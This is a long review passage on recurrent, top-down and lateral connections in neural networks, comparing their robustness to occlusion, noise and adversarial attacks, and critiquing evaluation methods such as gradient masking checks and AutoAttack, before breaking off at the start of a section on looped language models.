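Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, built four versions of a small network with two hidden layers. One had only bottom-up connections. The other three added a top-down connection from the second layer to the first, lateral connections within both layers, or both. These three ran for four timesteps.

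Two larger feedforward networks served as controls for the number of weights. One had twice as many features in each layer, and the other had larger filters, so each unit received input from a wider patch of the image. The table gives error rates on three tasks: digits covered by 50 scattered fragments, five overlapping digits, and handwritten digits under strong Gaussian noise.

| Network | Weights | Fragments | Overlapping digits | Noise |
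|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up only | 9,898 | 75.63% | 19.57% | 39.04% |
| Bottom-up, more features | 38,218 | 68.49% | 16.50% | 35.15% |
| Bottom-up, larger filters | 26,794 | 29.58% | 13.97% | 17.44% |
| With top-down | 19,114 | 17.01% | 15.80% | 8.69% |
| With lateral | 28,330 | 11.13% | 12.31% | 11.51% |
| With both | 37,546 | 9.32% | 11.50% | 8.85% |

The number of weights does not explain these results, because the network with top-down feedback beat both enlarged feedforward networks on fragments and noise with fewer weights than either. But on overlapping digits, the network with larger filters did better. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that larger filters provide some of the same benefit as a loop, because both let a unit use information from a wider area of the image.

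Lateral connections helped more than top-down connections with fragments, but less with noise. Adding top-down feedback to the network that already had lateral connections cut its error with 50 fragments from 11.13% to 9.32%, but made almost no difference with 30 fragments (3.72% against 3.70%). Under strong noise, top-down connections seem to account for all of the improvement, since adding lateral connections to the network that had them did not reduce the error further.

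The comparison between lateral and top-down connections is not quite even, because the lateral connections added 18,432 weights and the top-down connection added only 9,216. Both hidden layers could have lateral connections, but only the first had a hidden layer above it to send signals down. The additional weights could explain some of the lateral connections' advantage on fragments.

Spoerer and colleagues also trained only one network of each type. Their significance tests show that the differences are unlikely to depend on the choice of test images, but not that retraining would give the same ranking. They considered retraining redundant, saying that networks of this kind end up performing very similarly. Later work found that individual networks can differ substantially. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural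 Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* as a reason for training many copies.

### Objects hidden behind other objects

Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019), in *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects*, used nearly the same set of networks on more realistic images and trained each type five times. In one dataset, two handwritten digits stood in front of the digit the network had to name. In the other, two household objects partly hid a third, which was one of 79 kinds. The researchers created both datasets in a simulated three-dimensional space, so they could also give the networks both a left-eye and a right-eye view.

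With a single view, the error rates were:

| Network | Digits | Household objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up only | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| Bottom-up, more features | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Bottom-up, larger filters | 11.9% | 21.2% |
| With top-down | 10.6% | 19.6% |
| With lateral | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| With both | 8.7% | 18.2% |

Adding top-down feedback to a network with lateral connections made no difference on digits. On household objects it reduced the error by 0.7 percentage points, which is small but several times the standard error across the five runs. Top-down feedback without lateral connections did not do significantly better on household objects than the feedforward network with more features, and with two views it did worse (7.0% error against 6.7%).

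A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (2019), offers a reason why top-down feedback gave weaker results. A top-down signal has already passed through pooling, which discards detail, and must then be enlarged to fit the layer below. A lateral signal stays in the same layer and avoids this loss. This explanation suits a task that requires finding the exact boundaries between shapes. Losing detail would matter less under random noise, where fine detail is unreliable anyway, which fits the pattern Spoerer and colleagues found.

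The companion paper also compared the last hidden layer's response to a partly hidden digit with its responses to the same digit in full view and to the digits in front of it. Over the timesteps, the response moved closer to the one for the target digit. After training, the lateral and top-down weights together summed to a slightly negative number, which suggests that the loops worked partly by suppressing activity caused by the digits in front. But the network had both kinds of connection, so this analysis can't separate their effects.

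Rao and Ballard's equations show that this kind of suppression can occur without a top-down signal. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* describes a model of the visual cortex with both suppression and top-down connections. The top-down connections filled in missing parts of objects, while inhibitory competition between units made the model more robust when much of the object was hidden.

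There is also evidence from beyond these small networks that lateral connections matter more. Greco et al. report that Kietzmann et al. (2019) removed each kind of connection in turn and found that lateral connections contributed more than top-down ones, both to recognising objects and to matching recordings of brain activity.

All these occlusion experiments tested networks on the kind of damage used in their training. They show that loops make it easier to learn to recognise hidden objects, but not whether loops would help a network trained only on clear pictures cope with damage.

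### Feedback with and without dropout

Greco and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether the benefit comes from top-down connections and to rule out several other explanations. They trained networks with three convolutional layers on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and ran them for ten timesteps on each image. Every network had lateral connections, including those that the paper calls "feedforward". Half also had a top-down connection from the third layer to the first.

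The researchers widened the layers of the lateral-only networks so that the two designs had almost the same number of weights (1,570,522 without feedback and 1,590,602 with it). They trained both designs with and without dropout, which randomly silences units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. They used dropout, with a 50% chance of silencing each unit, to imitate the variability of real neurons. They trained ten copies of each of the four types from different random starting weights.

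All four types of network reached about 70% accuracy on clean test images, averaged over the timesteps. The lateral-only networks were slightly more accurate than the feedback networks, with or without dropout.

Under Gaussian noise, feedback helped networks trained with dropout but hurt those trained without it. Networks with both feedback and dropout beat every other type as the noise increased, and they kept their accuracy for longer over the ten timesteps. Greco and colleagues conclude that feedback alone did not make the networks robust. They add that earlier studies comparing feedback with lateral recurrence did not use dropout, which might explain why those studies found so little benefit.

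That explanation is incomplete, since Spoerer and colleagues found that top-down connections clearly helped under strong noise even without dropout. The two experiments used different images, network sizes and training, any of which could explain the disagreement. Greco and colleagues also tried only one dropout rate, so it is unclear how much dropout is needed for feedback to help, or whether another method of preventing overfitting would work as well.

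Their noise test was also unusual because the network received a new noisy version of the same picture at every timestep, as in a grainy video of a still object. Averaging ten independent versions would reduce the noise to about a third. Both designs could combine information over time through their lateral connections, so the comparison is still fair. But some of the advantage of feedback might come from combining the versions more effectively, which wouldn't help with a single noisy picture.

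### A weak test of adversarial robustness

Greco and colleagues also tested the networks on images altered by FGSM, the one-step attack, using ε between 0.01 and 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. The networks with both feedback and dropout again did best as the attack grew stronger. Without dropout, the feedback networks also beat the lateral-only ones when ε was large, so in this test feedback gave some benefit by itself.

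The attack was even weaker than an ordinary one-step attack, because Greco and colleagues calculated the changes using the gradients of a separate two-layer network, then showed the altered images to the networks they were testing. Changes designed to fool one network often fool another, but usually less reliably, as the CNN-F results illustrated. So the FGSM results show resistance to one kind of perturbation calculated on another network, but provide little evidence about an attacker who can calculate gradients through the feedback network itself or take more than one step.

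### How feedback changed the activity

To find the cause of the improvement, Greco and colleagues next examined the first layer, where the top-down signal joins the signal from the image. For each pair of classes, such as cats and trucks, they measured the distance between the average responses in the image signal, the top-down signal and the combined activity. The pattern of distances in the combined activity was closer to the pattern in the top-down signal than to the one in the image signal. This was true for clean, noisy and attacked images, and dropout generally made the resemblance to the top-down signal stronger.

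Greco and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which the activity varied. In lateral-only networks, dropout greatly increased this number. The number stayed lower in networks with both feedback and dropout, where it fell after the top-down signal was added to the activity. They argue that dropout prevents units from depending on one another, while feedback keeps the activity of the whole layer stable.

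This account resembles the hope behind predictive coding that feedback returns a damaged input to a narrow set of familiar patterns. But on noisy images, the combined activity of the feedback networks had more dimensions with dropout than without, even though the networks with dropout were more accurate. A narrower set of patterns therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

A third analysis measured how much information random groups of up to 200 first-layer units carried about an image's class. With dropout, the top-down signal and the combined activity carried more information when the images were noisy or attacked, and less when they were clean. The information also increased more steeply as the groups grew, which suggests it was spread across many units. For the top-down signal on noisy images, the slope was about 50% steeper with dropout than without.

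These measurements compare networks that already differ in accuracy, so they do not establish what caused the robustness. A direct test would be to disturb or remove the top-down signal in a trained network and check whether its accuracy under noise falls to that of the lateral-only networks.

### Speed, and the depth of the loop

Greco and colleagues also let each network stop as soon as its uncertainty fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold that best balanced accuracy and time, counting one percentage point of accuracy as equal to 1% of the ten timesteps. Under this rule, the networks with feedback and dropout were about twice as fast as lateral-only networks without dropout, and about 10% less accurate. Which network is preferable depends on the task, and accuracy would probably matter more than speed for sorting medical scans.

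The feedback may have contributed little to this speed. The plotted stopping times range from roughly one timestep to a little over two, and the top-down signal first reaches the early layer at the second timestep. Many of the fastest answers must therefore have come before any feedback arrived. If feedback helped with those answers, it did so by changing what the network learned during training.

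This experiment leaves open the possibility that the benefit comes from greater depth rather than from top-down connections themselves. The longest path through the unrolled lateral-only network has 12 convolutions, three on the first timestep and one on each of the other nine. With feedback, the longest path has 49, four on the first timestep and five on each of the other nine. Of those five, two enlarge the top-down signal, one combines it with the image signal, and the upper two layers contribute one each. The two designs have almost the same number of weights, but the feedback network can apply a much longer sequence of operations to the image.

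### Extra layers instead of a loop

In *Architecture of the brain's visual system enhances network stability and performance*, Velarde, Makse and Parra (2023) compared adding a loop with adding depth. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers built from groups of ResNet18 layers. The first had two groups, the second had the same two groups with a loop, and the third had three groups and no loop.

The deeper network was the most accurate on clean images, at 90.2%. The two-group network reached 81.3% without the loop and only 78.2% with it. The loop raised accuracy on the training images from 87.2% to 94.1%, so the looped network apparently overfitted. Under Gaussian noise, the looped network became more accurate than the same network without the loop once the noise exceeded about a tenth of the natural variation in pixel values, and more accurate than the deeper network at about a third.

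This is evidence that a loop can provide robustness to noise that an extra group of layers does not. It isn't evidence for top-down feedback, however, because the loop returns a layer's activity to the same layer. Velarde and colleagues call this a feedback connection "of distance 0", but in the terms used here it is lateral recurrence.

In a second experiment, on finding objects in photographs, the researchers added connections from each layer back to itself and to the layer below. A three-layer network with these loops found small objects better than a five-layer network without them. This supports adding loops rather than more layers, but it doesn't show which kind of connection was responsible, because the researchers added both together.

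Maniquet and colleagues tested fifteen networks, including two deeper feedforward controls. Each control had about as many weights as one of the larger looped networks and recognised cluttered and partly hidden objects about as well. The most accurate network by far was VGG16, which is feedforward and had the most weights. In one family of looped networks, the version with only lateral connections and the version with only top-down connections did not differ significantly in average accuracy.

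Maniquet and colleagues also looked for tasks on which one kind of loop did unusually well, as Spoerer and colleagues had found for fragments and noise. The networks ranked in broadly the same order across 17 viewing conditions, except on two of the hardest occlusion conditions, where even the large networks struggled. None of the conditions included Gaussian noise, the case in which top-down feedback had seemed most useful.

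Using twenty copies of each network makes these averages somewhat more stable, but the copies were not fully independent. Maniquet and colleagues started all twenty from a single version already trained on ImageNet and varied only the later training on their eight categories, so an unlucky start in the first stage would affect all twenty.

The result also depends on how network size is measured. Maniquet and colleagues note that their looped networks would compare better if networks were matched by number of units instead of number of weights.

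### When the loop is switched off

Feedback might also help mainly by improving how a network trains. *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) tested this with VGG16. They added lateral connections and top-down connections between neighbouring stages, and trained the network on ImageNet with four passes round the loops. They measured its accuracy on the first pass, before any signal had travelled round a loop. At that point the network has the same structure and number of weights as ordinary VGG16.

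Nearly all of the looped network's improvement over ordinary VGG16 appeared on its first pass. With vehicles partly hidden behind other objects, accuracy was 34.5% for VGG16, 50.0% for the looped network on its first pass and 50.7% after four more passes. Under an FGSM attack, the corresponding figures were 42.5%, 47.2% and 47.9%. A network trained with only one pass round the loops had almost the same accuracy under heavy noise as one trained with four.

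To find out what had changed, Yan and colleagues grouped the activity in a middle layer into clusters corresponding to object parts, such as an eye or a wheel. The clusters were no more useful for recognising objects than those in ordinary VGG16, but more image patches stayed in their original cluster under heavy noise. The first pass had become better at recognising the same parts through the noise.

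Tests with one kind of connection removed complicate the story. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs under the heaviest Gaussian noise.

| Connections added to VGG16 | First pass | After four more passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.98% | – |
| Lateral only | 15.11% | 16.01% |
| Top-down only | 11.29% | 16.09% |
| Both | 17.97% | 18.20% |

When the network had only top-down connections, its first pass was worse than ordinary VGG16, and the whole gain came from the later passes. Top-down feedback improved the first pass only when lateral connections were also present. Yan and colleagues suggest that top-down feedback may control the more detailed processing in the lateral connections. After four passes, top-down connections alone and lateral connections alone had produced almost identical gains.

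Yan and colleagues started from VGG16 and trained it further with the loops, but they compared it with standard VGG16 rather than a copy given the same further training without loops. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the first-pass improvement came from the training alone. They also report only one accuracy for each network, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

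If the first-pass result holds up, an engineer could train a network with both kinds of loop, remove the loops afterwards and keep about 96% of the gain under the heaviest noise. The network would then need no more computation per image than ordinary VGG16.

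## Attacks designed for networks that iterate

A network with a loop can look robust only because standard attacks handle loops badly. CNN-F showed signs of this, and Greco and colleagues calculated their attack on a separate network that had no loop. Researchers have to attack the loop itself to find out how robust a looped network is.

### How a loop can hide a weakness

Many looped networks settle into one of several stable states, called attractors. Ganjidoost and Orchard picture their image-cleaning network as a landscape of valleys. If an attacked image has crossed the classifier's decision boundary but still lies on the slope of the right valley, the loop carries it back down. But the same movement can make it harder for an attacker who relies on gradients to find the route into the next valley.

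A loop with a single number shows how this happens. The input x sets the starting activity h, and each timestep computes

h ← 1.5h − 0.5h³

For inputs between −1 and 1, the activity moves towards 1 if it starts above zero and towards −1 if it starts below. If the network answers "cat" when the final activity is positive and "dog" when it is negative, an attacker who can change x by up to 0.4 can turn an input of 0.3 into −0.1, which changes the answer from "cat" to "dog". To find that change by following the gradient, the attacker needs the slope, which is how much the final activity changes for a tiny change in x.

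| Timesteps | Activity from x = 0.3 | Slope at x = 0.3 | Activity from x = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.437 | 1.365 | −0.150 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 1.551 | −0.328 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.128 | −0.659 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.0016 | −0.845 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.0000001 | −0.966 |

Within a few more timesteps the slope is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The loop does erase tiny changes, but a change of just over 0.3 still flips the answer, as it would without the loop. The attacker can avoid the problem by using the slope after one timestep, which is large and points in the right direction.

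The slope vanishes in this example because x enters the loop only at the start. Predify uses the image again at every timestep, so its gradient is less likely to vanish completely. Gradients can also explode. If each timestep multiplies a small change by 1.2, fifty timesteps multiply it by about 9,100, and the gradient becomes a poor guide to the effect of any realistically sized change.

Some loops contain steps that have no usable gradient, such as rounding or CNN-F's abrupt switches. An attacker can run the real step forwards but substitute a smooth function when calculating the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The usual substitute is the identity function, which treats the step as if it changed nothing. This approximation may be close enough for one step, but the errors can build up over forty steps.

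Random starting states also make attacks harder, because each run of the network gives a different gradient. Attackers therefore average the gradients from many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). Averaging 20 runs cuts the random error by a factor of about 4.5, and averaging 200 cuts it by a factor of about 14, but the attack then takes 20 or 200 times as much computation.

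### Signs of masking and the checks for it

Certain patterns in the results suggest that gradient masking is making a network look more robust than it is:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack with the same ε.
- An attack that ignores the network's gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them.
- Images designed to fool a different network work better than images designed for this one.
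- Accuracy hardly falls, or even rises, when the attacker takes more steps or has a larger ε.

A network can pass all these checks and still have misleading gradients, so researchers also need to attack it in several ways. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for classifiers that optimise something while they process an image. The tester should first try images that fool the same classifier without its loop, then attacks that need no gradients, then strong gradient attacks through the whole system. If the gradients fail, the tester should try several substitutes for the difficult steps, including gradients from intermediate states. If the system is random, the tester should average over runs or fix the random numbers. In every case, the tester should also try to design an attack for the particular defence.

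The standard test for ordinary classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives every attack in the set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists four:

- Auto-PGD, which tries to cause any wrong answer by increasing the usual classification loss.
- A targeted version of Auto-PGD, whose loss depends on ratios between differences in the label scores, so that multiplying all the scores by the same number does not weaken the attack.
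- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses the network's output scores but not its gradients.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, which makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. But none of the four attacks was designed for networks with loops, and all except Square Attack rely on backpropagated gradients, which a loop can disrupt.

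### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine published defences that adjust either the image or the network's activity during classification. The table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The "base model" is the same classifier without the defence. Every test used an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale except the one for closed-loop control, which used 2.

| Defence | What it adjusts | Reported | Re-tested | Base model | Time per image, relative to base |
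|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differential equation | Activity | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Activity | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Counter-attack on all labels | Image | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raising confidence in the first answer | Image | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Matching altered copies of the image | Image | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One-step learned correction | Image | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
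| Lowering an attack detector's score | Image | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restoring natural image structure | Image | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Denoising with a generative model | Image | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every defence did worse than originally reported, and four did worse than the base model alone. The only large improvement came from the generative denoiser, which raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%, still far below what adversarial training achieves without extra computation at test time.

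Closed-loop control adds small offsets to each layer's activity and adjusts them by gradient descent. Its designers calculated their attack on the base model alone, arguing that attacking the full defence was infeasible. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy under the same kind of attack, compared with the original 50%. They then treated the final offsets as fixed numbers and calculated the gradient through the last forward pass only. An attack using this crude approximation reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and Auto-PGD with the same gradient reduced it to 5.6%.

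The stable differential equation defence, which passes the classifier's features through a layer whose activity changes continuously towards a stable state, appeared robust because of a flaw in its evaluation. Its designers had run AutoAttack on the base model and tested the resulting images on the full network. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image by default, and the base model was already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD to find the most damaging change to every image, whether or not it fooled the base model, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. This is only 17 images out of 1,000 below the base model's 53.9%, so it is safer to conclude that the layer added no robustness than that it reduced it.

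In the original tests of the defence that matches altered copies of the image, FGSM often beat PGD, which is one of the warning signs. Croce and colleagues broke this defence by averaging the gradients over all the intermediate images its loop produced. Randomness accounted for part of the apparent robustness of the defence that restores natural structure. Its accuracy was 58.4% when the attack averaged over the random choices and 56.4% when Croce and colleagues held those choices fixed.

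These defences only partly resemble top-down feedback. Seven of the nine change the image, not the classifier, as Ganjidoost and Orchard's cleaning network does. Most of them calculate the change by backpropagating a score from later layers to the pixels, so information does travel downwards while the system processes the image. But no learned connection carries it, and the classifier makes an ordinary forward pass on the corrected image. The defence that raises confidence in the first answer is a pure case of a top-level guess changing the input. Because it changes the image to fit the classifier's first label, it almost never corrects a wrong one.

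Closed-loop control comes closest to predictive coding. At each layer, it is designed to reduce the difference between the activity and a reconstruction of it. It adjusts all the offsets together, so an error in a later layer can change an earlier layer. Unlike in predictive coding, each reconstruction comes from a compressed copy of the same layer rather than from the layer above. Its failure shows how much accuracy a network can lose when the attack accounts for the corrections, but doesn't prove that Predify would fail in the same way.

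### Networks that run until they settle

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer over and over until the output stops changing. If x is the image and f is the layer, the settled state z* satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

As with a looped transformer, this loop can count as top-down or lateral, depending on where one draws the layer boundaries. Researchers hoped these models would be robust because a small change to the image might barely change the settled state.

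Training software normally avoids backpropagating through every timestep of such a model. It uses a formula for the gradient at the settled state:

∂L/∂x = (∂f/∂x)(I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹(∂L/∂z)

Here L is the loss and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the effects of a small change over every pass around the loop. The formula saves a lot of memory, but it is exact only if the network has settled.

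In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) adversarially trained one model but allowed it only eight iterations, too few for it to settle. Its accuracy was 78.24% on clean CIFAR-10 images and slightly higher, 79.97%, under a ten-step PGD attack that used the formula. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps did not lower accuracy (80.10%). An attack with a different estimate of the gradient reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 5.95%.

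Intermediate states can be misleading even when a model settles. Yang and colleagues allowed another model 50 iterations and tried reading its answer early. Under a standard attack on the final state, the early answer was 75.25% accurate and the final answer 37.77%. When they aimed the attack at the intermediate states, the early answer's accuracy fell to 12.44%, so the first result overstated how well stopping early protects the model.

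Their best defence was to average the states from all iterations. The table compares models that used this defence with feedforward networks of about the same size. All the models had adversarial training, and the scores for the equilibrium models come from the strongest attack of each kind.

| Network | Weights | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
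| Equilibrium model, large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium models competitive with the feedforward networks or slightly better. The larger one beat its counterpart under AutoAttack. But a model is only as robust as its result under the most successful attack, and by that measure both equilibrium models were slightly behind (47.12% against 48.51%, and 51.70% against 52.19%). They also lost more accuracy on clean images, though they had faced attacks designed for their weaknesses. Overall, the loop seems to have made little difference.

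Adversarial training provided nearly all the robustness. An equilibrium model trained normally had 92.53% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack when its output was read from the final state. Reading the output after one iteration raised accuracy under attack to 1.31% but lowered clean accuracy to 38.81%.

Later designs are meant to fix the underlying mathematical problems. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) reviews several that guarantee a single settled state or limit how fast the output can change, which makes it possible to prove robustness to small perturbations. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes a version with exact gradients, intended to make training more stable. Exact gradients would also make gradient-based attacks more reliable.

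### Feedback between neighbouring layers

Equilibrium propagation is a training method for networks that have real top-down connections. Each layer receives signals from the layer below and the layer above. In simplified form, the activity sₙ of layer n follows the rule

sₙ ← Wₙsₙ₋₁ + Wₙ₊₁ᵀsₙ₊₁

The same weights carry signals in both directions, with ᵀ marking the reverse direction. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) describes training in two phases. The network first settles freely with an image as input. The training program then nudges the output towards the correct label, and the network settles again. The change to each weight depends only on how the activity of the layers it connects differs between the two settled states.

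*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) tested networks of this kind with four convolutional layers and no adversarial training. It compared them with feedforward networks of similar depth, small vision transformers and adversarially trained networks, using five copies of each. The table gives accuracy under Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

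| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | Square, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, clean | AutoAttack, ε = 3 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 88% | 13% | 67% | 15% | 7% |
| Vision transformer | 85% | 15% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| Feedback | 88% | 47% | 64% | 27% | 6% |
| Adversarially trained | 74% | 55% | 56% | 51% | 26% |

The feedback network resisted Square Attack almost as well as the adversarially trained one, without losing accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. It also did best on every type of natural corruption except reduced contrast. But under AutoAttack, its advantage over the feedforward network was moderate at an ε of 3 and disappeared by 8. The results for Predify were similar, in that an attacker needed a somewhat larger change but still succeeded.

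Mansingh and colleagues describe the network's robustness as comparable to that of adversarially trained networks, based partly on an average of 58% across attacks and strengths, compared with 60–61% for adversarial training. That average includes very small perturbations, which a network can withstand without being robust at the sizes that matter. Their AutoAttack results for the feedback network on CIFAR-10 are also unusable, because the published row is identical to the network's results under a different PGD attack.

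Mansingh and colleagues checked for gradient masking. If the loop were hiding the gradients, running it for longer should have made the network look more robust, but its accuracy under PGD fell and levelled off after about 60 timesteps. The CIFAR-100 results agree with this. Square Attack alone left the feedback network with 24% accuracy at an ε of 8, so the gradient attacks in AutoAttack must have found many mistakes that Square missed. They also point out that earlier tests of predictive-coding feedback, including Predify's, ran for very few timesteps, which could be misleading.

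The comparison still can't isolate the effect of top-down connections. The feedforward network lacked feedback, but it also had normalisation layers and learned by ordinary backpropagation. A better comparison would train both networks by the same method, or train the feedback network by backpropagation through its timesteps. Equilibrium propagation is also slow on ordinary hardware and sensitive to its settings, which has so far limited it to small networks.

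### Robustness from oscillating units

The highest recent accuracy for a looped network without adversarial training comes from a design with no top-down connections. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) replaced ordinary units with small rotating arrows. The idea comes from the Kuramoto model in physics, which explains how fireflies or pendulums fall into step. If θᵢ is the angle of arrow i, it turns at the rate

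ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the arrow's own speed. A positive Jᵢⱼ pulls arrows i and j into line, and a negative one pushes them in opposite directions. The network also turns each arrow towards a direction calculated from the image. All the arrows that influence one another belong to the same layer, so the loop is lateral. Layers pass their results forwards only.

Miyato and colleagues trained a three-layer version of the oscillator network on clean CIFAR-10 images. It kept 58.91% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging over its random starting states, compared with zero for an ordinary ResNet-18. Habibi and colleagues built on this with oscillatory predictive learning, which adds their predictive training on altered views before the oscillator network learns to classify. They tested the predictive training and the oscillator network separately under the same attack, with an ε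 of 8 and each gradient averaged over 20 runs.

| Network | Predictive training first? | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillator network | No | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillator network | Yes | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Predictive training did not improve the ResNet's accuracy but raised the oscillator network's by almost 12 points. The 76.63% is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. The method also improved accuracy on all 15 types of natural corruption that Habibi and colleagues tested, raising the average from 80.69% to 82.61%.

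The robustness is sensitive to small design changes. When Habibi and colleagues let the arrows point in four dimensions instead of two, accuracy on clean images rose to 92.06%, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. Running the two-dimensional network for five timesteps in each layer instead of three reduced clean accuracy to 65.36% and accuracy under attack to 54.05%.

Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows are so tightly coupled that no single unit can follow the attacker's change, whereas four-dimensional arrows leave room for the change to take effect. This is plausible, but they have not tested it directly. Miyato and colleagues' experiments suggest another possible explanation. They found that two-dimensional arrows kept fluctuating from one timestep to the next, and that these networks failed to learn other tasks such as Sudoku. The fluctuations might actually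 overwhelm an attacker's change, or they might only make the gradient hard to follow.

One ablation shows how delicate the effect is. Each update normally removes the part of the force that points along the arrow, because only the sideways part can turn it. Leaving out this step changes how far the arrow turns on each update, but accuracy under attack fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, while accuracy on naturally corrupted images rose from 78.3% to 82.4%. If the oscillators cleaned up damaged images in general, the two figures would probably move together.

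Noise during training explains only part of the result. Miyato and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with Gaussian noise until its clean accuracy roughly matched the oscillator network's. The ResNet's accuracy under attack was 25.5%, well above zero but far short of 64.9%.

Several of Habibi and colleagues' checks count against gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with ten steps to 76.10% with 100, so the extra steps caused more errors. Accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so the gradient attacks were more successful. A version with fixed starting states scored 76.81%, so randomness cannot be the main source of the robustness.

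Transferred attacks gave a more worrying result. Habibi and colleagues used PGD to create images that fool a ResNet-50, then showed them to the oscillator network. Its accuracy fell to 70.59%, compared with 76.63% under the direct attack, which had full access to the network's own gradients. The direct attack therefore missed damaging changes within the permitted limit for at least roughly 6% of the test images, which is one of the standard signs of masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that 76.63% is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further. The transferred attack already shows that the network's worst-case accuracy is 70.59% or lower.

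In their wider search over settings, two runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13% under attack, and this gap is unexplained. One row may contain a mistake. If not, some copies of the network are much less robust than the small standard deviation in the main result suggests.

### Comparison with the best adversarial training

The usual standard of comparison is RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, but Habibi and colleagues cite a higher score for one by Amini and colleagues.

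| Model | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8 | Test | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | Standard AutoAttack | 1.43 × 10²¹ |
| Amini and colleagues | 75.28% | Standard AutoAttack | More than 10²¹ |
| Oscillatory predictive learning | 76.63% | AutoAttack for random models | 3.99 × 10¹⁸ |

The oscillator network, which appears to come first, was tested with a different version of AutoAttack. This version, meant for random models, uses only the two Auto-PGD attacks, with averaging, and leaves out FAB and Square. RobustBench excludes random models because they are harder to evaluate. The oscillator network's score under the transferred attack, 70.59%, is lower than those of both adversarially trained models.

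Its clearest advantage is that training took about 358 times less computation than Bartoldson and colleagues' model. That would remain impressive even if a better attack lowered its score by several more points. Researchers could easily improve the comparison by running all four standard attacks on the version with fixed starting states. They could also start Auto-PGD from the images that fooled the ResNet-50, so that the attack begins near mistakes it would otherwise miss.

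## Looped language models on longer and harder problems

An image classifier with feedback uses its loop to revise its interpretation of one picture, while a looped language model does more computation on the same text before producing the next token. In principle, the language model can therefore use more steps on harder problems.

### Which layers repeat and what they send back

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which its layers then update. Within a layer, attention lets each position in the text take in information from earlier positions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes looped transformers as having a block of layers that repeats, sometimes with a few opening layers before it and a few closing layers after it that lead to the prediction. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion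 weights, has two opening layers, a repeating block of four and two closing layers. Ouro, another looped model, repeats its entire stack, which has 24 layers in the smaller version.

In the simplest design, the text enters once. If e stands for the embeddings and B for the whole block, then

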